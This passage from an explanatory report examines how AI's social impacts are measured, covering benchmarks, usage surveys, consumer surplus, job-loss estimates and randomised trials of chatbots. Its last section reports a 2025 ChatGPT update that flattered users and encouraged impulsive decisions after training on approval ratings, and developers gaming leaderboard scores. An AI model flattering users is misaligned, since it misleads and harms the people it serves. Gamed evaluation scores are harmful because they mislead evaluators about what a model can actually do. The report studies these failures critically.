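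The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, and reviewers on the team rated the pressure on the models as significant or extreme in 71 percent of the conversations they checked. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against reading the failure rates as estimates of how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use.

Another weakness is that the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested. It came second overall on both helpful and harmful behaviour, behind GPT-5.6 Terra, which is from the same company. The two may really have behaved best, but a judge from a different company would make the ranking more convincing. Nineteen outside experts checked a sample of conversations, and Luna agreed with the majority in 83.3 percent of the cases that several experts rated. This is reassuring, though their review covered only 18 of the 809 criteria. The experts also disagreed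 among themselves, most of all about whether a chatbot had helped someone learn step by step.

The ranking also depends on weights, as country rankings do. The main results count every conversation equally, so KORA and a Stanford list of harms, which have the most criteria, make up about a third of the total. If each benchmark counts equally, Luna drops from second to fourth at avoiding harm. The public website also turns scores into letter grades, giving Luna a B− for 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+ for 0.69. This makes a small difference look important, as do the cutoffs between the UNDP's groups of countries.

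No real users took part in these conversations, so even a perfect judge could not tell from them what happens to people. Six turns are too few to show a dependence that builds over months, and a company's finished product may behave differently from the bare model because it adds memory, safeguards or a learning mode. Some criteria may not suit everyone. Models lost points for recommending a choice when the user could have worked it out, but an adult with two job offers may want a recommendation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that passing the tests on agency doesn't show that users become more independent, and they call their scores proxies for human impact.

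### From a concept to a measure

People can agree that something like agency matters while meaning different things by it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, is therefore a social-science measurement problem. Social scientists have spent decades measuring contested ideas such as democracy and ideology. Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level framework from that work, using text that demeans social groups as their example.

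| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by demeaning text |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition: which groups count, and which patterns, such as comparing people to animals |
| Measurement instruments | Instructions for the people who label the text, and a rule for adding up their counts |
| Measurements | The amount of demeaning text in a set of a model's answers |

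In their view, AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. In two widely used tests of stereotyping, for instance, paid online workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. The US census made a similar mistake with unemployment in 1930. People who know nothing about machine learning can also object to a definition once it is written down. Someone with a disability might point out that it misses text that calls disabled people "inspirational".

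*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all. Almost half came with no argument or evidence that they measured the right thing.

Wallach and colleagues also list ways to check validity. Researchers can compare a measure with an established measure of the same thing, or check that it isn't just measuring something similar, such as general rudeness. They can also test whether it predicts real-world outcomes. There is no evidence yet that ImpactBench's scores do. The natural test of its learning scores would be whether people who use the higher-scoring models can later solve more problems unaided.

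People can define a concept carefully and still disagree about which definition is right. One group might define agency as making decisions without help, and another as getting what one wants with little effort. Each could build a valid test of its definition, and the same chatbot could pass one and fail the other.

### What developers and outsiders report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined which tests of this sort are published. They read 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, looking for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. They scored each source on each subject, giving 0 if it reported nothing,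 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and outside papers 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from the method, because the researchers found outside papers by searching for each subject, so those papers were likely to cover it in detail, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out. But the method can't explain why some companies reported less over time. Meta published detailed tests for bias with its early language models, but only vague mentions with the most recent release in the study. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023.

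The researchers also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help a product get adopted, affect business results or are required by regulation. These motives fit the decline in reporting, but ten interviews can't establish how common they are.

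Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer knows how much computing power went into training it or what the data labellers earned. Just 8 percent of developers' reports covered working conditions, and outsiders published almost nothing on them. The scores measure how fully a source describes a test, so a bad test described thoroughly could get a 3.

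Reuel and colleagues left out effects on people and society, such as changes in inequality, trust and jobs, because these depend on how people use a model. A developer could therefore score 3 on all seven subjects without reporting anything about these effects.

### Who uses AI, and for what

Surveys of AI use produce very different figures depending on the question. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) collects several for the United States. The share of adults who used generative AI rose from 48 percent in early 2025 to 56 percent late that year. In December 2025, 38 percent of workers used language models. A Gallup survey found that 12 percent of workers used generative AI every day, and another study estimated that between 1 and 7 percent of working hours involved it. These figures are compatible, but someone who hears only the share of adults may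 think AI has changed work far more than someone who hears only the share of working hours.

Official surveys on AI mostly ask businesses whether they use it. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 percent of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The US Census Bureau used to ask companies whether they used AI to produce goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function. The reported share then rose sharply, presumably mostly because of the new wording.

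AI companies can see what people do with their products, but survey takers can't. In 2025 a team including OpenAI researchers ran automated classifiers over a large sample of ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance, information and writing made up more than three quarters of consumers' messages, and over 70 percent were unrelated to work. A measure of productivity alone would therefore miss most of what consumers do with ChatGPT.

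Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes similar data in its Economic Index. In the January report, Anthropic (2026) introduced five measures, including how complex a task is, how much Claude decides on its own and whether it succeeds. It produces them by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. A transcript usually ends before anyone has used the result, so Claude can judge whether a spreadsheet looks finished but not whether it led to a good decision.

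By June the index also covered what people's conversations produced. Anthropic (2026) found that 93 percent of conversations in its chat and office products produced an output, most often an explanation (17 percent) or a document (15 percent). Anthropic also claims that more valuable work uses more computing power. It estimates a task's value from the typical wage in the occupation that normally does it, so a marketing plan counts as valuable because marketing managers earn about $80 an hour, whether or not anyone reads it.

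For the same report, Anthropic linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Among respondents, 86 percent said AI made them faster, 68 percent said they learned more with it, and 57 percent felt it had made their skills more valuable. The sample was far from typical, since only 12 percent were women and about 30 percent worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers. Anthropic also acknowledges that people's skills can get worse while they report learning more. The survey and ImpactBench suggest opposite effects of AI on learning, but neither measured what anyone had learned.

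Users' expectations about jobs are just as hard to interpret. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), users who reported the largest gains in speed were more worried about losing their jobs. In the June survey, people who handed whole tasks to Claude most often were more optimistic about their pay and job security. Both results could be right, since saving time differs from delegating whole tasks, but neither measures how many people lost work.

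### What people would want for giving it up

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate AI's benefit to users in dollars. They measure consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. Free chatbots can create a lot of surplus while adding little to GDP.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a payment. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. If 40 percent of the people offered $50 refuse, about 40 percent of users value a month of access at more than $50. A curve fitted through the refusal rates at all seven amounts shows how values vary across users, and the area under the curve gives the average. The paper explains that people who accept would also save any subscription fee, so their answers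 already take the price into account.

In March 2026 the average was $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. The national total follows from

yearly surplus = average monthly value × number of users × 12

which gives $124.50 × 115.3 million × 12, or about $172 billion. By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab. That increase came from new users, because the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

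The value users placed on AI was very unevenly distributed. The median in March was only about $11, so half of users would have given up AI for a month for that amount or less. Suppose four users would accept $2, $10, $13 and $475. Their average is $125 and their median is $11.50, close to the real figures, but one person accounts for 95 percent of the total. In the survey, 12 percent of people refused even $500. The researchers counted no value above that amount, so the true average could be higher.

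The question was also hypothetical. Nobody received money or lost access, and people may answer differently when the choice is real. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that this bias should be similar in each survey, which makes the trend more reliable than the level. They also compare the surplus with $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025 to argue that users get most of the benefit. But that revenue figure comes from a July 2025 forecast, so the comparison is rough and already out of date.

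A bigger problem is that a high price doesn't always mean a large benefit. A student may want $200 to give up a chatbot while her classmates keep theirs, but prefer that nobody in the class had one. Someone who can't stop talking to a companion chatbot may also demand a high price, just as a heavy smoker might for a month without cigarettes. The surplus also leaves out effects on people other than the user, such as a translator who has lost customers. The researchers state that their study is not a full analysis of welfare and does not cover such side effects.

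Still, this is the only one of these measures that researchers repeat, connect directly to AI and express as a benefit to people. It also suggests that the effect would be hard to find in wellbeing surveys. The average value is about $1,500 a year, or roughly £1,100. The British Treasury values a point of life satisfaction at £13,000, so this is equivalent to less than a tenth of a point, which only a very large study could detect.

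### Which goals have an outcome measure

For some goals, one-off studies supplement these figures. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026), testimony to a US Senate committee, lists trials and other research in customer support, software development, legal analysis, writing and education. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite randomised trials of a chatbot for mental health treatment and of the effects of chatbot use on people's emotional and social lives. Such trials measure outcomes, but each covers particular people and a particular product at one time, so they don't form an indicator a country could track from year to year.

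| Societal goal | Closest measure tied to AI | Does it measure an outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Material living standards | Consumer surplus | Yes, but only for users |
| Productive work | Trials in particular jobs | Yes, in those jobs |
| Learning | Trials in education, benchmark scores | Only the trials do |
| Health | Trials of particular products, benchmark scores | Only the trials do |
| Social connection | A few trials, benchmark scores | Only the trials do |
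| Secure employment | Users' expectations about their jobs | No |
| A clean environment | Some developers' figures on energy and emissions | Partly, and reporting has declined |
| Equality | Differences in use and in surplus between groups | Partly, but not for people who don't use AI |
| Trust and democracy | Scattered tests of how models behave | No |

Albert Biderman found a similar pattern in the 1960s, when official statistics covered health and economic growth much better than democracy. Coverage is again best where a market or an established profession already had a way to measure success. Economists could estimate consumer surplus, teachers had exams and doctors had clinical trials, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure how a chatbot affects a person's trust in the courts.

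The UN's dashboard covers several of the goals in the lower half of the table, such as equality and trust, but it doesn't report them separately for people who use AI and people who don't. If AI use and distrust both rise in the same year, the two national averages can't show whether the people who became less trusting are the ones who use AI.

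## How can a change in society be credited to AI?

If office employment falls while companies are adopting AI, the cause may be AI, or companies may have stopped hiring because borrowing became expensive. The employment figures would look the same either way. Researchers can't observe the same country without AI, so they have to estimate what its employment would have been.

### The missing office jobs

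In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which estimated the counterfactual by extending the 2005–19 trend in US white-collar employment. If that trend had continued, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There are about 31.9 million, as Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs*, so about 1.5 million are missing. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Fewer than half of the missing jobs were therefore lost after April 2023. The rest were never created, which fits the researchers' view that companies stopped hiring rather than laying people off.

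The report's subtitle begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", but its researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed to this narrowing.

The size of the gap also depends on the assumed path. If employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than the old trend, no jobs are missing. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* instead assumes that employment in finance, information, and professional and business services would have kept growing at its 2015–19 rate of 1.9 percent a year, which gives about 3 million missing jobs. The two estimates cover somewhat different groups of jobs, but the choice of years probably explains part of the difference.

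Levanon argues that a temporary cause should have faded by now. Employment in these industries was almost back on trend in late 2022, but the gap has widened since. The information industry, which includes much of the technology sector, accounts for less than a tenth of the gap, so overhiring by technology companies can't fully explain it. These are good reasons to doubt that a brief shock is responsible, but they don't show that AI is, because any lasting slowdown in growth would keep widening the gap.

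### Separating AI from interest rates

Better evidence comes from comparing occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or help with. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records for millions of American workers. After allowing for shocks that hit whole firms, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in government records. Young workers' employment in the most exposed industries and states fell by 12 percent over ten quarters, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

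These comparisons rule out causes that affected all young workers equally, but a different cause may have hit the exposed jobs harder. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that interest rates did. They are economists at Google, which has an interest in the answer, but their evidence is worth taking seriously:

- Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT appeared.
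- Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in the two best-known exposed jobs, software engineering and customer service, had happened by June 2023. Few companies could have reorganised their work around a new chatbot so quickly.
- About 38 percent of the most exposed workers are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent of the least exposed. These industries are unusually sensitive to borrowing costs.
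- Advertisements for exposed jobs also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

They also point out that a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and it hires and dismisses nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues replace the people who age out of them.

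The argument about timing is strong for 2022 and 2023 but has little bearing on later years. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors responded by adding controls for other causes. *What is really happening to jobs*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that with these controls, the declines among young workers become notable only in 2024. By then, AI models were better and more companies used them, so AI is a more plausible cause.

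Unemployment figures are harder to reconcile. SIEPR calculated that the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. But *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young. These workers were taking longer to find new jobs, not losing jobs faster than others. Researchers score exposure in several ways, which may explain the disagreement. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. It did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely, which suggests a possible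 cause other than AI.

If cheaper borrowing revived hiring in other jobs sensitive to interest rates but not in those AI can do, interest rates would become a poor explanation. Researchers could also compare similar workplaces that did and did not adopt AI. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in Denmark and found no effect on workers' hours or earnings, although the study dates from 2025. For now, it is reasonable to think AI has reduced hiring of some young office workers since 2024. The figure of 1.5 million is the gap between employment and an old trend, and nobody has shown how much of that gap is due to AI.

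### When the effect is small

Jobs at least leave payroll records. For wellbeing, researchers depend on surveys, and a worthwhile effect can disappear in a national average. Suppose AI raises life satisfaction by 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for the 30 percent of people who use it, and does nothing for anyone else. The national average then rises by

0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 points

To find out whether the average really rose between two years, researchers would need a new random sample each year of

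respondents = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ change)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. If answers have a standard deviation of 2, the required sample is 2 × 7.84 × (2 ÷ 0.03)², or about 70,000 people a year. Gallup's world survey typically interviews about 1,000 people per country each year. A sample of that size could reliably detect only changes of about 0.25 points or more, which is over eight times the 0.03-point change used here.

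A bigger survey would measure a change in average life satisfaction more precisely, but it would not show what caused the change, even if it covered everyone in the country. In the first year of the pandemic, Britain's average fell by more than a quarter of a point, which is at least nine times the effect discussed here and enough to hide it.

A direct comparison of users and non-users needs only about 6,000 people per group, as estimated earlier, because the non-users do not dilute the effect. But people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. A randomised trial solves this by assigning access to AI at random. Other causes, such as a recession or a sunny spring, then affect both groups about equally.

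### Trials of chatbots

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of an AI wellbeing tool at several institutions, illustrates why the comparison group matters. Loneliness fell over the semester among people who received the tool, but it also fell in the control group, presumably because people made friends as the term went on. The decline was significantly steeper among those who had the tool, and only that difference can be credited to it. Surveying only the tool's users, before and after the semester, would have made the whole decline look like the tool's effect.

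The best-known trial of general chatbot use came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which includes the trial as one of its studies, reports that the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups. The groups combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

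Using ChatGPT by voice rather than text seemed at first to reduce loneliness and emotional dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people.

Random assignment does least to support the last result, though news reports often focused on it. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum, so the result may only reflect that lonely people talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without it.

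The trial was also small for the effects that matter here. Each of the three modes had about 327 people. By the formula above, a simple comparison of two modes could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, which is 0.44 points on the life satisfaction scale. Knowing people's starting scores makes a trial somewhat more sensitive, but an effect of 0.1 points would probably still have been missed.

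*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a later experiment that varied a single trait of the AI. Researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People felt more positive while talking to the relationship-seeking versions, by about 2.5 points on a percentage scale. After a month, though, their emotional health was no different from that of people who had talked to the more distant versions. People assigned to talk about emotional matters ended up slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those assigned to talk about politics.

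A company that looked only at users' mood during conversations would have concluded that the warmer AI was better for them. The confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which excludes large benefits and large harms. But on a life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2, 0.05 standard deviations equals 0.1 points, so even this trial does not rule out an effect as big as the one in the example.

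Studies without random assignment can follow people for longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, but only 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained use predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because heavy users spent less time with other people. But those who answered the second survey may differ from those who didn't, and people who were already getting lonelier may have been more likely to keep using the service. By contrast, *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

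### Experiments with social media

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues tested the effects of Facebook by paying people to give it up. Before the 2018 midterm elections, they recruited American users, selected about 1,700 who were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for $102 or less, and randomly chose which of them to pay to do it. Those who deactivated their accounts freed up about an hour a day, and their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised views on political issues.

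A larger project repeated the experiment before the 2020 election with almost 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users. Some stayed away for six weeks and others for only the first week, so both groups were willing to leave. The longer break improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

The same method would suit AI. The survey that put AI's value to American users at $124.50 a month asked whether they would give it up, but nobody actually did. Paying a random group of users to stop for a month would show how stopping affected their work, learning and friendships, including in ways they hadn't expected.

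The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested the effect of changing social media rather than removing it. Its organisers, led by Jonathan Stray at the University of California, Berkeley, invited researchers to submit new algorithms for ranking posts, and tested five of them on 9,386 users for six months around the 2024 American election. A browser extension reordered posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, so the team didn't need the companies' help. On average, the new algorithms reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on wellbeing.

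The table applies the sample size formula to these results.

| Change | Effect, in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 0.09 (wellbeing) | about 1,900 |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 0.06 (emotional state) | about 4,400 |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 0.04 (emotional state) | about 9,800 |
| New ranking algorithms, 2024 | 0.03 (hostility between parties) | about 17,400 |

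The researchers needed fewer people in some cases because they also measured each person's starting level. Still, if giving up Facebook altogether changes wellbeing by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, a typical change to a chatbot will probably have a smaller effect, and a trial with a few hundred people will be too small to detect it.

### Roll-outs at work

Companies often introduce a new tool gradually. If one team gets it in March and another in June, the second team's results from March to June help show how the first would have done without it. This works if managers didn't choose the order by how well the teams were doing.

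Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied such a roll-out among more than 5,000 customer support agents. According to SIEPR, an AI assistant helped agents solve 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30 percent. The most skilled didn't get faster, and the quality of their answers fell slightly.

Averages can also hide people who lose. When researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant, the less skilled ones earned lower revenues and profits than similar entrepreneurs without it. They tended to follow generic advice that didn't suit their businesses, while stronger entrepreneurs chose suggestions that suited theirs. A call centre agent can see fairly soon whether an answer solved the customer's problem, but a shopkeeper may take months to learn that a new pricing plan was a mistake.

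Comparing companies that chose to buy AI with those that didn't gives much weaker evidence. In one study that SIEPR cites, employment at American firms that adopted AI grew by 10 percent over the next two years. AI may have helped them grow, but a firm that is already expanding also has more money to spend on AI.

### What trials miss

Most trials measure what happens to a person who gets AI while the rest of society stays the same. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and researchers give half of them an AI tool that improves their applications. The users get 6 of the jobs and the others get 4. The tool appears to have raised an applicant's chance of a job from 8 to 12 percent. But if all 100 applicants had it, there would still be only 10 jobs. The trial accurately measured an advantage over other applicants, which disappears once everyone has the tool.

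Researchers can detect whether helping some people harms others by varying how many people in a place get help. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of this kind for job counselling in France. The researchers offered counselling to none, some or all of the eligible young job seekers in each of 235 local areas. People who got it found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of job seekers in the same areas who didn't. A similar trial of AI could give whole towns or schools access at different times. It would need many towns, because people in the same town share a local economy and don't count as independent cases.

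The same problem arises in social life. In an experiment with American college students, Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted about $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks if other students stayed, but would have paid about $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. A trial that removes one person from the network can't measure what life would be like if nobody used it, because it only measures how it feels to be the one person who leaves.

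Trials can also miss effects that reach the comparison group. Suppose AI-generated videos make people doubt real ones. People without access to AI see the same videos, so trust may fall equally in both groups. The trial would then find no effect, even though AI had damaged trust across the whole country.

Slow changes are also hard to credit to AI. A junior lawyer who uses AI for every first draft may produce better work this year but be a worse senior lawyer in ten years. Few trials last longer than a few months, and people drop out of those that do.

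Random assignment can also change what researchers are measuring. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* compared people who talked to an AI with people who talked to a human stranger, and found that the AI was better only for those who had chosen it. A trial that assigns people to a chatbot may therefore understate its benefit to people who want one. Being assigned to the AI still shifted people's preferences, so a trial could also create some of the demand it was meant to study.

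### Checking one kind of evidence against another

Trials, roll-outs and national indicators have different weaknesses, so researchers can use each to check the others. A trial or roll-out gives an effect per user. Multiplying it by the amount of use gives a prediction for the country, which they can compare with the national figures.

The earlier estimate was that between 1 and 7 percent of American working hours involved generative AI. If each of those hours became 15 percent more productive, as work at the call centre did, output per hour across the economy would rise by between 0.15 and about 1 percent. A sudden rise of 5 percent would need another explanation, such as much wider use, larger gains than the call centre's or a cause other than AI. If productivity didn't rise at all, the saved time might be going into checking the AI's work, or the gains might be too small to separate from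 normal variation.

National figures can also point to effects that trials miss. If trials found that users became slightly less lonely, but loneliness rose fastest in places where AI use grew fastest, researchers would have a reason to look for harm to non-users, such as friends who no longer get calls. They would still have to check whether those places differed in other ways. A good next step would be to study roll-outs that reach different towns or schools at different times, since these cover everyone in a place and still provide a comparison.

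Likewise, if AI explains most of the 1.5 million missing office jobs, hiring should have slowed more in workplaces that adopted it heavily than in similar workplaces that did not. That difference might not appear if adopters took business from other firms, which then cut jobs too. Researchers would therefore need to look at whole industries or regions as well as individual firms.

### Evaluating second-order effects

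AI researchers do little to establish which changes in society can be credited to AI. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's first-order effects, which are its immediate outputs, from its second-order effects, which are the longer-term results of people using it. NASA had a similar interest in the space programme's effects on society. Benchmarks measure only first-order effects, so Schwartz and colleagues want AI researchers, measurement specialists and social scientists to build shared methods for studying AI in real use. They recommend that evaluators and the people affected first agree on a theory of change, which sets out how the system is supposed to lead to the desired outcome.

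Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, found a similar gap even among researchers who build AI to help charities and governments. The field tends to treat deployment as the end of the work, and often doesn't demand rigorous evidence that a deployed system did any good. Wilder and Zhou want researchers to ask whether better predictions led to better outcomes. A hospital's warning system for sepsis, for example, may identify patients earlier without saving any of them if the nurses already knew who was ill.

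The main practical objection to trials is that models change before studies end. The OpenAI and MIT trial used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. This is a serious problem for judging a particular model, but less serious for studying how people respond to AI. Leaving Facebook improved people's wellbeing by similar small amounts in 2018 and 2020, although the company kept changing the product. Chatbots are changing much faster than Facebook did, so their effects may be less stable, but researchers could check this by repeating a trial.

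Researchers can also design trials that remain useful after a model is updated. They can test a trait that many models share, as the relationship-seeking experiment did, or give people access to whichever version is current. Companies could randomly choose which users get a new model first, making each release a small trial, but this would measure only the difference between one version and the next. Measuring the total effect of AI requires a comparison with people who go without it. As AI spreads into schools, workplaces and phones, such people will become harder to find and less like everyone else.

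## How do AI developers and AI systems respond to being scored?

A trial can show that a chatbot improves some measure of its users' lives. But if the developer then adjusts the product to raise that measure, it may keep rising after the benefit has stopped. Campbell's law predicts this for social indicators. Technology companies have already had this problem with measures they chose partly to benefit their users.

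### Facebook's measure of meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed the goal of the company's News Feed from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for wellbeing than interacting with other people, and he expected time spent on the site to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation based on internal documents, found that the company was also motivated by a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, which it feared would eventually lead people to leave.

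To measure how "meaningful" a post was, Facebook gave it one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected. Before multipliers, a holiday photo with 200 likes would earn 200 points. A post with 20 likes and 20 long comments would earn 620, even if the commenters were insulting each other.

After the change, Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a divisive post about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, while articles on self-care and animals had trouble spreading. A Polish political party estimated that the change had led it to make 80 percent of its posts negative, up from half. Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the new system amplified angry voices.

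Some of this evidence is weak, because BuzzFeed was losing traffic and had a reason to complain, and political hostility was also growing for other reasons. According to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company maintained that engaging with friends and family was better for people's wellbeing than the alternative. That may be true, but the formula also rewarded arguments. The most telling evidence came from the company's repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, in which many users said their feeds had got worse. Over the same period, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users.

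Two years after Facebook introduced its interaction score (MSI) in the name of wellbeing, the score became a reason to reject a change meant to help users. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped using the likelihood of long reshare chains to boost posts about health and civic matters. Early tests suggested that this reduced the spread of false content. When staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but according to a memo, the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

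### An update trained on approval

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update that flattered ChatGPT users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

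OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem, and none of them specifically measured flattery. The company tried the update on a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. But users' approval had also helped to train the model, so this check had the same weakness it was supposed to detect. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were good.

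OpenAI's account of its own mistake does not establish how much each change contributed, but it is fairly credible because the company had little to gain from admitting that it had overruled its testers. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block releases over such concerns even when the numbers look good. The second promise is probably more useful, since developers can also train a model to pass a flattery test. OpenAI noticed the flattery after two days of monitoring, but it would not have noticed so quickly if the update had made students learn less.

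### Choosing the best of 27 scores

Developers also compete on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site assumes that each model has some underlying quality R, and that

chance that model 1 beats model 2 = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

An arena ranks models by finding the quality scores that best fit all the votes. The top models' scores are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model would win only 58 percent of votes against the 20th, so a little luck can move a model several places.

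Developers could take advantage of luck in leaderboard scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many versions of a model anonymously and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. To see how much luck could matter, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

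LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that these two scores were within the normal margin of error. That is correct, but anyone who can choose between scores benefits from the error. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95 percent intervals, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues suggested larger gains but gave inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both figures come from a simulation in which they chose how much the versions differed. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes arrive. This is compatible with the 20 points above, because luck affects scores less when they are based on more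 votes. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on it.

Besides luck, customised entries can make leaderboard scores misleading. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the leaderboard that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview cited by Branford and Kraft that the results "were fudged a little bit". More votes would not have corrected this, because voters may really have preferred the customised version. Its score was weak evidence of how good the version that everyone else could use was.

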